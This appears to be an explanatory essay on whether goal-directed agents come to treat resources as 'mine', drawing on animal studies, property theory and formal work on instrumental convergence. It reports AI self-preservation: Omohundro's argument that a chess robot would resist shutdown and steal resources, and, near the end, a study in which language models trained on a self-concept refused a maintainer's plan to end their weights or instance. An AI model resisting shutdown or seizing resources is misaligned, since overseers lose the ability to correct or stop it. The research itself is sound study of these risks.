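# Do instrumentally rational agents come to divide resources into "mine" and "yours"?

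## What does it mean to treat a resource as one's own?

Ownership gives a person or group a say over a thing that others don't have. It is probably universal among humans. The oldest known law codes, from Iraq more than 3,700 years ago, specify when owners are liable for harm their belongings cause. Philosophers have long disagreed about where ownership comes from. Hobbes and Hume considered it an invention of law and culture, while Locke considered it natural.

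A newer version of the question covers all agents, not just humans, where an agent is anything that acts to bring about a goal. Would an agent that reasons well about what its goal requires come to divide resources into "mine" and "yours"? Or do people do this because of how our species happened to evolve and what our cultures teach? The answer depends a good deal on what "mine" means, and the word combines several ideas.

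Picture two delivery robots, A and B, and one charged spare battery in the depot they share. A picks the battery up and settles when to plug it in and which route to spend it on. That is **control**: being able to direct the use of a resource. B rolls over and pulls at the battery, and A burns some of its own charge pulling back. That is **defence**, bearing costs to keep a resource one already controls. Next a technician offers A an identical battery in exchange, at once and without risk, with a little extra charge thrown in. A refuses. Nothing about A's deliveries explains the refusal, so A must value this battery more because A holds it, apart from its usefulness. Call that **attachment**. (Its best-known human form is the endowment effect: people ask more to give up a thing than they would have paid to get it.)

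Now A leaves the battery on a shelf and drives off. B is running low and could take it, but leaves it there. This is **respect**, which means leaving alone what another agent holds, even when one could use it. If B does take the battery, the other robots in the depot may do nothing, or they may make B return it. If they reliably make B return it, the depot has **property**, which is possession that a community recognises and third parties enforce.

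Control, defence, respect for others' possessions and attachment can each occur without the others. Strassmann and Queller (2014) point out in *Privatization and Property in Biology* that an animal that scatters its food in hidden stores keeps control of it by concealment and memory, without defending it. A thief controls and defends his loot without respecting other people's possessions. A robot might fight hard for a battery without being attached to it, and swap it a minute later for a better one.

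### Telling respect from fear

Respect is especially hard to observe, because an agent that holds back out of fear behaves in the same way. Dominant long-tailed macaques leave a subordinate's food container alone if the subordinate can carry it, but not if it is fixed in place. They may recognise a claim, or they may just want to avoid a fight with an animal that has its hands on the food.

In *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020) put pairs of chimpanzees or bonobos in separate rooms, so they could not fight, with an apparatus between them. Each ape worked for two pieces of food, wrapped in its own colour of paper, by pushing them along a transparent tube until they dropped onto trays. Either ape could then pull any tray to its own side. In the key test, one ape could reach the trays 45 seconds before the other. Chimpanzees with this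 head start took all four pieces in 95% of trials, and bonobos in 85%. Pairs of four-year-old children, working for gummy bears on a similar machine, did so in 4%. When a child did take a partner's sweet, the child handed it back more than half the time.

What the children said while collecting the sweets suggests that they were taking their own rather than simply sharing equally. About 60% of what they said about the task referred to whose sweets were whose, and almost none of it mentioned fairness. Their choices alone couldn't distinguish the two explanations, because each child had earned two sweets and an equal split would have given the same result.

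The comparison is weakened by a difference in setup. A closed door separated the apes, while the children shared a room, where a partner could protest (some did) and an adult stood with her back turned. The ape result is therefore good evidence that these apes take everything when nothing stops them, or at least that they don't see work at a tube as creating a claim. It is less clear why the children held back. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019), in *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, also tested children whose partner was absent. Some children in every society they studied still left the partner's things alone, but how strongly children respected ownership varied considerably between societies.

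### Possession and property

Much of the theory about how ownership arises uses the word "property" for what is really control plus defence. Hodgson (2015) criticises other economists for this in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*. He defines possession as control of a resource, which is a relation between a person and a thing. Property is a legally sanctioned right that requires at least three parties, two who make a deal and an authority that upholds it, so Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could possess things but not own them.

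Hodgson mainly criticizes definitions of property rights based on what a person can in fact do. Yoram Barzel, an influential theorist of property rights, defined them as a person's ability to consume the services of an asset, directly or through exchange. Hodgson objects that, under this definition, a thief who manages to keep the goods acquires a substantial property right in them. He also rejects Douglas Allen's definition, the ability to freely exercise a choice, because it "would apply to robots or any living species". This objection also helps classify the behavior of robots, since it implies that whatever a solitary machine can do with a battery counts as possession rather than property.

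Barzel (2015), in *What are 'property rights', and why do they matter*, replied that "economic rights" and "legal rights" are different concepts, that both are descriptive rather than prescriptive, and that both help to analyse behaviour. Hodgson thinks the disagreement goes beyond terminology, because the terms obscure a difference in motive. If law mattered only through its penalties, people would break it whenever they stood to gain. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who surveyed several hundred people in Chicago and found that such calculations had relatively little effect on whether they obeyed the law, while a sense of obligation had more. These were survey answers, so people may have made their motives sound better than they were. If human property rests partly on a willingness to comply that no calculation of advantage explains, then an agent that only calculates might possess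 things and fight for them without having property in the way people do.

Hodgson says little about biology, beyond granting that possessive instincts probably evolved and denying that this makes them property. Pagano, in *Property, Possession and Knowledge*, extends the argument to animals under the heading "The myth of bourgeois animals". In the hawk-dove game, a well-known model in biology, animals can come to fight for what they hold and give way over what others hold. Pagano objects that this truce lasts only while fighting does an animal more harm than the prize is worth, which is often not the case for a strong animal facing a weak one. Weak animals need a community that punishes aggressors to protect them, and nothing in the model produces one.

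Strassmann and Queller apply the disputed word "property" to a beaver's pond and a squirrel's hoard because the animal controls, protects and invests in them. But they acknowledge that only humans have higher-level institutions that guard a holding while its owner is away, and suggest this is one reason property is rarer in other species. An animal without such institutions must carry its goods, hide them, or stay close. The biologists and their critics agree on most of the facts. A bird driving off an intruder is evidence of defence. The intruder's retreat may be evidence of respect or only of fear, but neither the defence nor the retreat is evidence of property unless other birds intervene.

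Hodgson holds that property requires a state with courts and a legislature. Cole (2015), in *‘Economic property rights’ as ‘nonsense upon stilts’*, sides with him against Barzel but requires only a community, of any size, that accepts shared rules about who is entitled to what. Bertram (2013), in *Property in the Moral Life of Human Beings*, reaches a similar conclusion by criticizing an argument of Hobbes and Kant. They held that nobody has reason to respect other people's holdings without an assurance of the same in return, and that only a state can give that assurance. Bertram replies that the need for assurance is overstated, and that small groups can supply enough of it themselves. Even Hobbes allowed that people without a state might band together for defence and keep their agreements. This seems right, so the depot can have property without a robot police force, as long as bystanders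 take A's side as a rule. Bertram considers such third-party action almost exclusively human, and outside our species he knows of evidence for it only in ravens.

### Goals, equilibria and conventions

**Instrumental rationality** is skill in choosing means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. A **final goal** is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an **instrumental goal** is something it wants because it serves another goal. If A's final goal is to deliver parcels, having a charged battery is an instrumental goal. Any substitute that does the job equally well has the same instrumental value, so attachment to a particular battery seems irrational at first, while controlling and defending it does not.

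When several agents choose at once, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. A **Nash equilibrium** is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Suppose A and B reach for the battery at the same time, and a struggle would damage each of them by more than the battery is worth. "A takes it, B waits" is then a Nash equilibrium, since B would only get hurt by grabbing and A would lose the battery by holding back. "B takes it, A waits" is another for the same reason, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

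Agents in this position need a way to settle on the same outcome. A **convention** is a pattern of behavior that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where a different pattern would have worked about as well if everyone had expected that one instead. Driving on the left is a standard example. "Whoever holds the battery keeps it", "whoever arrives second gets it" and "take turns" could all be conventions.

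Biologists need a version of these ideas that applies to creatures that may not reason. An **evolutionarily stable strategy**, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. Pagano explains that giving way in every dispute is not an ESS, because a single fighter in a population that did so would win every disputed resource. Natural selection can produce an ESS without any animal calculating its advantages. A boundary found throughout a species may therefore show that drawing it is, or once was, advantageous, but not that any animal worked this out.

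### Three candidate answers

One answer to the title question is **convergence**, the view that any capable agent will divide resources into "mine" and "yours". Almost any goal takes resources, and it is hard to plan around a resource that a rival can take at any moment. AI theorists call the general idea instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Tummolini (2023) suggests a different route to ownership concepts, arguing partly from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that they can develop as a by-product of curious exploration. If convergence is right, the division should appear in agents that share no history and grow sharper as they become more capable. Evidence against it would be capable agents that compete for scarce resources, lose by failing to hold on to them, and still mark nothing as their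 own.

Social insects complicate that test. Strassmann and Queller note that they have little or no individual property, and that the colony holds the nest and the stores. An ant may therefore seem to be a counterexample to convergence, though a defender could reply that the colony is the real agent. That may be fair, but researchers have to define the agent before looking at the evidence, or no finding could count against their answer.

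Others hold that the boundary is a **human quirk**. Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, traces people's intuitions about ownership to evolved features of the human mind. Wilson (2018), in *The Meaning of Property in Things*, calls property "a Universal and Uniquely Human Custom", which puts more weight on culture. On either account, an AI system would divide resources as we do only because it had learned to from what people write and do. It should then copy our oddities as well as the useful parts, and a system that learned without human examples should lack those oddities. Evidence against this view would be agents with no human ancestry and no human data developing the same pattern. Language models cannot settle the question alone, because a model that guards its files was trained on a great deal of human text and also has tasks to finish, so its behavior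 fits the quirk view and convergence equally well.

The remaining candidate is **convention**. Rational agents need some rule for settling disputes, and "the holder keeps it" is one of several that would work. Krier (2008) complains that legal scholars mostly ignore this view of how property rights arise and have left it to biologists and game theorists. The view predicts boundaries wherever disputes are damaging, but it also predicts that the boundaries will vary, so some populations should favour the latecomer or take turns. If holders almost always won, in unrelated species and in machines, that would count against it.

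*The Elements of Possession* (Smith, 2014) explains possession through conventions that form around whatever stands out to everyone. Holding a thing may stand out to nearly any creature that can see, so a uniform rule could still be a convention. The better test would be to make some other feature stand out and see whether the rule follows it. This account would have more difficulty explaining respect for possession that persisted when agents had nothing to lose by disputing it.

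Each of these answers may be right about a different part of treating a resource as "mine", so they conflict less than they seem to. Bertram combines two of them. He thinks that systems of property emerge because they are useful to communities, and that their details are shaped by inherited human biases, such as children's tendency to treat the first person they see with a toy as its owner. The predictions therefore need to be stated separately for each part.

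| | Convergence | Human quirk | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Any capable agent seeks it | Agents take up what a task needs and drop it afterwards | Goes to whomever the local rule favours |
| Defence | Whenever keeping costs less than replacing | Stronger than the stakes justify, in humans and their imitators | By holders, but only where the rule favours holders |
| Attachment | None, unless it somehow pays | Present in humans and their imitators, absent elsewhere | No prediction |
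| Respect | Only while taking costs more than it brings | Learned from people, and as variable as they are | Wherever disputes are costly and agents expect others to follow the rule |

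## Does having a goal give an agent reason to acquire and keep resources?

A delivery robot with a charged spare battery can make more deliveries than the same robot without one. The battery would still be useful if the robot's goal were to map a cave or guard a warehouse. The convergence view starts from this observation.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent that. It also has reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because they would help it play. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others in the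 process, so Omohundro concluded that it would try to steal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his wording, which says that some things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both are right, we can predict something about an agent's behavior without knowing its final goal.

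The same reasoning applies to keeping a resource. Suppose robot A can make ten more deliveries today with its spare battery and six without it, and that fetching a replacement would take as long as three deliveries. If A loses the battery, its best response is to fetch another, so it makes three fewer deliveries. A should therefore resist losing the battery if resistance will succeed and use up less than three deliveries' worth of effort, and let go if it would use up more.

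The case for keeping resources for the distant future also assumes that the agent will still have the same goal then. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a rational agent might let a goal lapse, and it would then no longer have that goal as a reason to keep the resources it had stored. It would still have reason to keep what it needs for its current task, as a robot halfway through its round needs its battery.

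### Stripping a region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the argument a mathematical form. In its model, the universe consists of a finite number of separate regions. At each step, a single agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and always finds the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

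For a given region, let *u* be the highest total score the agent can reach in all the other regions without taking resources from this one. Suppose the agent could collect resources from the region without any permanent loss, and use them to carry out a plan that scores more than *u* elsewhere. If the agent is indifferent to the region, every optimal plan takes resources from it, because a plan that takes nothing scores at most *u* elsewhere and the region's own state doesn't affect the total. If the agent cares a little about the region, so that its state can change the total by at most Δ, the agent still takes resources whenever the better plan scores more than *u* + Δ elsewhere.

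Their toy example, the Bit Universe, is divided into regions, each a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or back, uses one unit. The agent wants 1s, and cares about them more in some regions than in others.

Take two regions of three bits each. Home starts as 000, and every 1 there is worth one point. Meadow starts as 101, and every 1 there is worth *w* points. Suppose first that *w* is zero. Using Home alone, the agent can burn one bit to flip another and finish with one point. If it burns all three bits in Meadow, it has enough energy to flip the whole of Home and finish with three. So it strips Meadow bare. Higher values of *w* give different results:

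| Value of a 1 in Meadow (*w*) | Home at the end | Meadow at the end | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 11X | 1X1 | 2 + 2*w* |
| Above 1 | 1XX | 111 | 1 + 3*w* |

With moderate concern for Meadow, the agent spares Meadow's 1s and burns its 0. With strong concern, it burns part of Home to turn Meadow's 0 into a 1. The agent doesn't leave Meadow as 101 at any value of *w*, so anyone else who lived there and wanted it to stay that way would be disappointed.

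Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that powerful machines would not leave humans alone just because resources are plentiful elsewhere, since an agent could take those resources and ours as well. It would leave ours only if collecting them used more resources than it yielded, which seems unlikely when sunlight alone delivers around ten million joules a day to each square meter of land. They similarly argue that the agent would trade with humans only as long as trading brought in more than force would.

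All of this assumes that the agent can find the best plan and that the world divides into independent regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both simplifications. They also acknowledge that the model can handle other agents only on the assumption that its one agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions.

### Counting goals

One can also leave the agent's goal open and ask which acts would be best under most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each carrying a reward. The agent maximizes its total reward, giving less weight to later rewards. Because the rewards are unknown, the method takes any assignment of rewards to states and considers every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. One act "tends" to be optimal, compared with another, if it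 is best in at least as many shuffles as the other.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in a single state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. It is patient enough to ignore the reward it gets on the way in. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. Shutdown is best in the two where it has the reward of 3, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had nine states, shutdown would be best in one case in ten.

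Thorstad's restatement of the general theorem compares two acts that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the possibilities after one act include a relabelled copy of all the possibilities after the other, the act with more possibilities tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the best the agent could do from that state, averaged over possible rewards and excluding the reward for the state itself. States with more options, in the theorem's sense, tend to have more power.

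This doesn't make seeking power optimal in every case. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes a choice between a state with power 3/4 and one with power 2/3, in which moving to the more powerful state is less likely to be optimal. Having more options is also different from having more resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but, as Thorstad notes, they give no extended argument for it. The conjecture is most plausible for resources that add options and remove none. A spare battery lets the robot take longer routes, but it is also heavy and needs guarding.

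### Is a useful thing worth pursuing?

Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims that Gallow separates in *Instrumental Divergence*. A resource may be useful to *have* even if it isn't rational to *pursue*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he would likely fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The choice of account affects how much an agent has reason to collect, since a second spare battery may barely raise the chance of delivering one last parcel.

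Gallow then gives an imaginary superintelligence random desires and works out what it would probably choose. Its desires cover everything about how the world goes, including what the agent does along the way. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more acts or several stages, the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later, and in many simple cases towards keeping its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

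The bias towards later choices appears in a game where the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once it takes one. With five prizes and random desires, the first is the agent's favorite only one time in five, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of 80%. Gallow shows that this bias can favor a dangerous option over a safe one. Suppose a safe option ends the game, while an agent that survives a round of Russian roulette faces the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible later choices, so the agent is biased towards it.

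The missing bias towards resources is a weaker objection than it sounds, because none of Gallow's examples contains anything that works like a battery or a bank balance. A resource is largely something that gives its holder more options. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) addresses this case by comparing the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent could bring about from different positions. If one position extends this range in every direction, an agent with random goals will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least some small risk to get there. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to working this way, though he admits that this idealizes them quite a bit.

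Tarsney also proves that such predictions are limited. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. A boost raises one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. For an easily pleased agent, which values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, the veto has an expected value of 1 and the boost 4/5. For a demanding agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the veto has an expected value of 1/2 and the boost 3/5. Neither power is greater for agents in general, and no other ranking of positions avoids this problem in every case. Most real choices make some options available and remove others, so we often can't predict which resource an agent would pursue just from knowing that it has *some* goal. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more when an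 agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and relatively little in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life.

Thorstad doubts that counting goals can predict what a particular agent will do. An agent that values shutdown above every alternative will shut down, even if most shuffles of its values would favor something else. Its values came from training, which may have been unlikely to produce the shuffled ones. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to enter it. Either designers could neutralize most agents this way, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. If the agent would treat them that way, we can learn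 little about shutdown by counting states either.

This is a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast, but less of one for the original argument about resources. A real machine counting sheep needs electricity however many states Dreamland has. Thorstad's main target is the claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is much stronger than the argument about resources requires. He grants that most people sometimes pursue money.

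An essay published by Human Progress objects that the thesis projects the motives of evolved creatures onto machines. No chess program resists a reboot just before checkmate, and designers can give a system goals that apply only while it is running and that new instructions can override. Such goals limit how long an agent has reason to hold resources and against whom, but they don't remove the reason. A robot told to deliver parcels until five o'clock needs charge until then. The objections still allow the modest claim that an agent with unfinished work has reason to control whatever the work requires, and to defend it when doing so would set the work back less than going without it or replacing it.

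### No term for who owns what

Robot B can do the same calculation as A. If A's battery would let B make four extra deliveries and struggling for it would lose B one, B should take it. B gains the same four deliveries whether the battery was lying unclaimed or A carried it across the depot an hour ago. A's possession affects B's calculation only because A can resist. If B holds back to avoid losing deliveries in a struggle, it will take the battery as soon as A is out of reach.

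None of these models has a variable for ownership. In the Bit Universe, a region where people live is like any other unless the agent's goal assigns it value. Turner and colleagues' theorem covers a single agent's options, and any rivals would just be part of the environment in their model. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another proposed. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses any. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. The models also assume clear boundaries between agents, but these are less clear when agents have copies or share goals.

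A goal can include respect for what others hold. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. But this restraint comes from his values, and according to the orthogonality thesis, an equally intelligent agent could have none of them. Instrumental convergence alone gives an agent reason to control and defend resources, and the same reason to take them from others when doing so requires little effort or risk.

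### How to tell attachment from good sense

To test whether an agent is attached to something it holds, we can compare its buying price, the most it would pay for the thing, with its selling price, the least it would accept to give it up. A high selling price alone doesn't show attachment, because the agent can have sensible reasons for it. If the thing matters only for its usefulness, the two prices should match, apart from differences due to wealth, trading costs, and what the agent has learned by holding it.

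Suppose A's utility is the square root of its credits, plus 1 if it has a spare battery. Because of the square root, each further credit is worth a little less than the one before. With 100 credits and no battery, A's utility is 10. If it buys the battery for 19 credits, it has 81 left and its utility is still 10 (9 + 1), so its buying price is 19 credits.

If A instead starts with both the battery and 100 credits, its utility is 11. It would need 121 credits to be as well off without the battery, so its selling price is 21, which is 2 more than the buying price. This difference is a wealth effect, since A now starts with everything the buyer had plus a battery. If A starts with the battery and 81 credits, its selling price is 19, the same as the buying price, because both prices now compare having a battery and 81 credits with having no battery and 100 credits. Wealth effects also shrink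 relative to the prices as an agent gets richer. With 10,000 credits instead of 100, the original buying and selling prices would be 199 and 201.

Trading costs widen the gap between an agent's buying and selling prices. If a sale costs each side one credit in lost time, the A that starts with 100 credits will pay at most 18 as a buyer and accept no less than 22 as a seller. Knowing more about the item it owns can widen the gap much further. Suppose a working battery is worth 20 credits, a dud is worth nothing, and half the batteries on sale are duds. An agent that values every credit equally would pay 10 for an untested battery, but would ask 20 for one it has used for a month and knows to be sound. A certified replacement would remove that reason for asking more.

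If A still asked 40 for a battery it would have bought for 19 after all these corrections, that would be attachment. The price gaps researchers have measured in people, and more recently in language models, need the same corrections before they count as evidence of attachment.

A capable agent might get rid of its attachments if it reviewed its own choices and noticed what they made it lose. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system will look for ways it could lose resources without gaining anything it values, and remove them if doing so doesn't use too many resources. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes its energy driving in circles. Attachment is a less obvious weakness. An agent that will pay up to 21 credits for something and sell it for 19 can lose two credits each time it buys and sells. One that buys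 at 19 and sells at 40 never loses credits this way, but it misses good trades. If someone offers A 30 credits for its battery while an identical one is on sale for 19, A could sell its battery, buy the other and have 11 more credits, but its attachment makes it refuse.

The agent might still have a reason to stay attached to its possessions. Omohundro mentions that an agent in conflict with others can gain by adopting a desire for retribution, even retribution that would set back its other goals, and letting its rivals see that it has this desire. Overvaluing its possessions could deter rivals in the same way, since B has little to gain from fighting over a 19-credit battery with a robot prepared to lose 40 credits to keep it. This works only if B can tell that the robot is prepared to take that loss, and an agent with no rivals would gain nothing from it.

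## Whose resources would a goal-directed agent count as its own?

Agent A wants paperclips to exist and can make one from each unit of steel it has. Agent B can make *e* clips from a unit, but only a share *s* of the steel it gets goes to clips, and the rest goes to things that don't matter to A. A unit of steel therefore yields one clip if A keeps it and an average of *e* × *s* clips if B gets it. A should hand the steel over if *e* × *s* is greater than 1 and keep it if the product is less than 1.

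A has an **impersonal goal**, which is a goal about how the world is, whoever brings it about. Suppose B has a better machine and makes two clips per unit (*e* = 2). A's best choice then depends on how far B shares its goal:

| B's goal | Share spent on clips (*s*) | Clips if A keeps the steel | Clips if B gets it | A should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 1 | 10 | 20 | Hand it over |
| Mostly shared | 0.7 | 10 | 14 | Hand it over |
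| Half shared | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | Do either |
| Slightly shared | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | Keep it |
| Opposed | 0 | 10 | 0 | Keep it |

Efficiency matters as much as shared goals. If B wants exactly what A wants but makes only half a clip per unit of steel, A should keep its steel, and B should give A any steel of its own. A should also take steel from B whenever *e* × *s* is below 1 and taking it uses up less than it gains. Most people spend almost none of their steel on paperclips, so A would have reason to take theirs. As with the robots' battery, it matters who currently holds the steel only because the holder may resist.

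A's reasons to protect steel don't depend on who holds it either. Suppose a thief is after ten units that B is about to turn into 20 clips. A should be willing to give up as many as 20 clips to stop the theft, but only 10 to save ten units of its own that it would have to use itself, because it would make only 10 clips from them.

An observer could still mistake the result for ownership. If B shares A's goal but its machine can take only six units, A should hand over six and keep four, which makes 16 clips. Each agent then has a pile and leaves the other's alone, but only because this split makes the most clips. If B gets a larger machine, A should hand over the other four units too.

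### "Clips made by me"

If A's goal changes from "clips exist" to "clips made by me", it becomes a **self-referring goal**, meaning one that mentions the agent itself. (Philosophers also call such goals indexical.) Clips that B makes no longer advance A's goal, so A should keep all ten units however efficient B is and whatever B wants, which restores the boundary between A's steel and B's.

The distinction between "mine" and "yours" returns even if B is an exact copy of A. Both want "clips made by me", but "me" refers to a different agent in each case, so each has reason to keep its own steel and take the other's. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), a paper about how agents should decide when there may be several copies of them, likewise notes that identical selfish copies have different preferences, while copies with a non-indexical goal put their winnings towards a common cause.

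How an agent uses its resources depends on the exact wording of its goal. If A's goal is "I have many paperclips", A can give B steel in exchange for, say, 12 of the 20 clips B makes from it, provided A can rely on B to hand them over. A copy of A with this goal would want the clips for itself, which makes it A's rival. But if A is Unit 7 and its goal is "clips made by Unit 7", a copy that inherits the goal should give A all its steel once it knows that it isn't Unit 7.

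An agent with a self-referring goal may even have reason to change that goal before it is copied. Suppose A's operators are about to replace it with two copies, each with five units of steel, and A regards both as its future self. One copy will have a machine that makes two clips per unit, and the other will have A's old machine, which makes one. If the copies inherit the goal "clips made by me", each will use its own steel, and they will make 15 clips in total. If A first changes the goal to "clips made by any of us", they will send all the steel to the better machine and make 20.

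*Anthropic decision theory* reaches a similar conclusion. A common ancestor would want its copies to cooperate, and agents that can change their definition of selfishness will have a motive to change it. After the copying, the copy at the old machine no longer has that motive, because it would go from making 5 clips to making none.

Exact copies might cooperate even if their goals are selfish, because they will make the same choice if they reason identically in identical situations. Suppose each has ten units and could gain by raiding the other if the other did nothing, but if both raided, each side would waste three units. Since the copies choose alike, either both raid and make 7 clips each, or both hold back and make 10 each. *Anthropic decision theory* says there are strong arguments that such agents should cooperate. But an agent that considers only what its own choice causes would still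 raid. The reasoning also no longer holds if the copies differ, which might happen after a week at different machines.

### Does acting require an "I"?

The change from "clips exist" to "clips made by me" raises the old philosophical question of whether anything can replace the word "I". In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He had believed all along that that shopper was making a mess, but he stopped only when he realized that he was the shopper and came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't explain why he stopped unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Perry called "I" an essential indexical. An indexical is a word like "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, or when or where.

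In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) extended the point from beliefs to desires. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Both want the world to be exactly as it is. If one of them also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but he wouldn't want the world to be any different. Lewis concluded that every desire is a desire to have some property oneself, and that only some of these desires are equivalent to wanting the world to be a certain way.

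This explains how A and its copy can want the same thing and still be rivals. Each wants to have the property of making many clips. If A makes 20 clips and the copy makes none, only A has that property. An agent with an impersonal goal would be just as happy if the copy made the 20 clips and A made none.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that acting requires thoughts about oneself as "I". In their example, François ducks under a table because someone is about to shoot him. The usual explanation includes his belief "I am François", but they think an explanation without it can be complete. Their explanation is that François believes that someone is about to shoot François, wants the shot to miss François, and believes that it will miss if François ducks.

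To show that action could work without an "I", Cappelen and Dever describe an agent that forms intentions about the world in general and acts when an intention matches something in its inventory of possible actions. A robot of this kind might intend both that a distant door close and that some steel go into a furnace. It acts only on the second intention, because it has an arm beside the furnace. It doesn't need to think of the arm as its own. Cappelen and Dever don't offer this as a theory of how people act.

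The reviewer in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on their book *The Inessential Indexical* accepts that many actions need no such thoughts, but argues that deliberate choices do. When Margo decides to play tennis, what she intends seems to be her own playing, and it would be strange for her to intend to perform someone else's action. Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, considers the case of "I" still open and the case for "now" much clearer. (Perry had an example of this too: a professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon but gets up only when he realizes that it starts now.)

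In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says that many critics misread him as claiming that acting requires an inner "I". If he sees a beer on the table in front of him, he can reach for it without any idea of himself, because the things he sees are the things around him. He claimed instead that words like "I" and "now" convey information that other ways of referring to the same thing do not.

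Neither side of this dispute gives A a reason to treat the steel as its own. If Cappelen and Dever are right, an agent can act without any idea of itself, so we can't infer from A's actions that it has an idea of a self that could own the steel. If they are wrong, A needs some self-locating beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as beliefs about one's own position in the world rather than about how the world is in itself. But A's goal can still be impersonal. Perry had to learn that he was the one spilling sugar, even if all he wanted was a clean floor. A may need to know that it is the one holding the steel just to give it away.

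### What "me" refers to in an AI system

In a self-referring goal, "me" has to refer to something, and for AI systems it is often unclear what. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, asks whether all copies of GPT-4's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) would be one person or many if GPT-4 turned out to be a person. He also asks what we should say if one copy then had a little more training. He isn't sure that these questions have definite answers.

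The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) gives one possible criterion. It defines an agent's "locus of the self" as the largest set that contains all the information used to calculate the agent's reward. The agent is self-interested if this set lies within its own body or hardware. The survey also considers what happens when the parts of such an agent lose contact and each has a copy of the same code.

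Suppose a controller runs two equally good paperclip machines and gets a reward for every clip its sensors count. While the machines are connected, it has no reason to favor one pile of steel over the other. If the connection fails, there are two agents, each rewarded only for the clips from its own machine, and each has a reason to want the other's steel, even though nobody has changed the code or the goal. According to the survey, if someone clones a self-interested agent by mistake, neither copy can perfectly control the other.

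Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a language model's idea of what "I" refers to affects what it protects. They trained versions of five models to say that "I" referred to the model's weights, the running process (the "instance"), the whole model family, the model's goal, or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" referred to and when it would end, none of which expressed wants or values.

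The researchers then described a maintainer who planned to end one of these five things. The trained versions refused to let the maintainer end whatever they had learned to identify with more often than the original models did. The increase was 45 percentage points for weights and 52 for the running process, but only 8 for the goal. In most cases, the trained versions became less protective of the other things.

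In another scenario, the maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work either to an identical system running elsewhere or to an unrelated one. Hao and Ho also asked whether an identical system would be the model itself:

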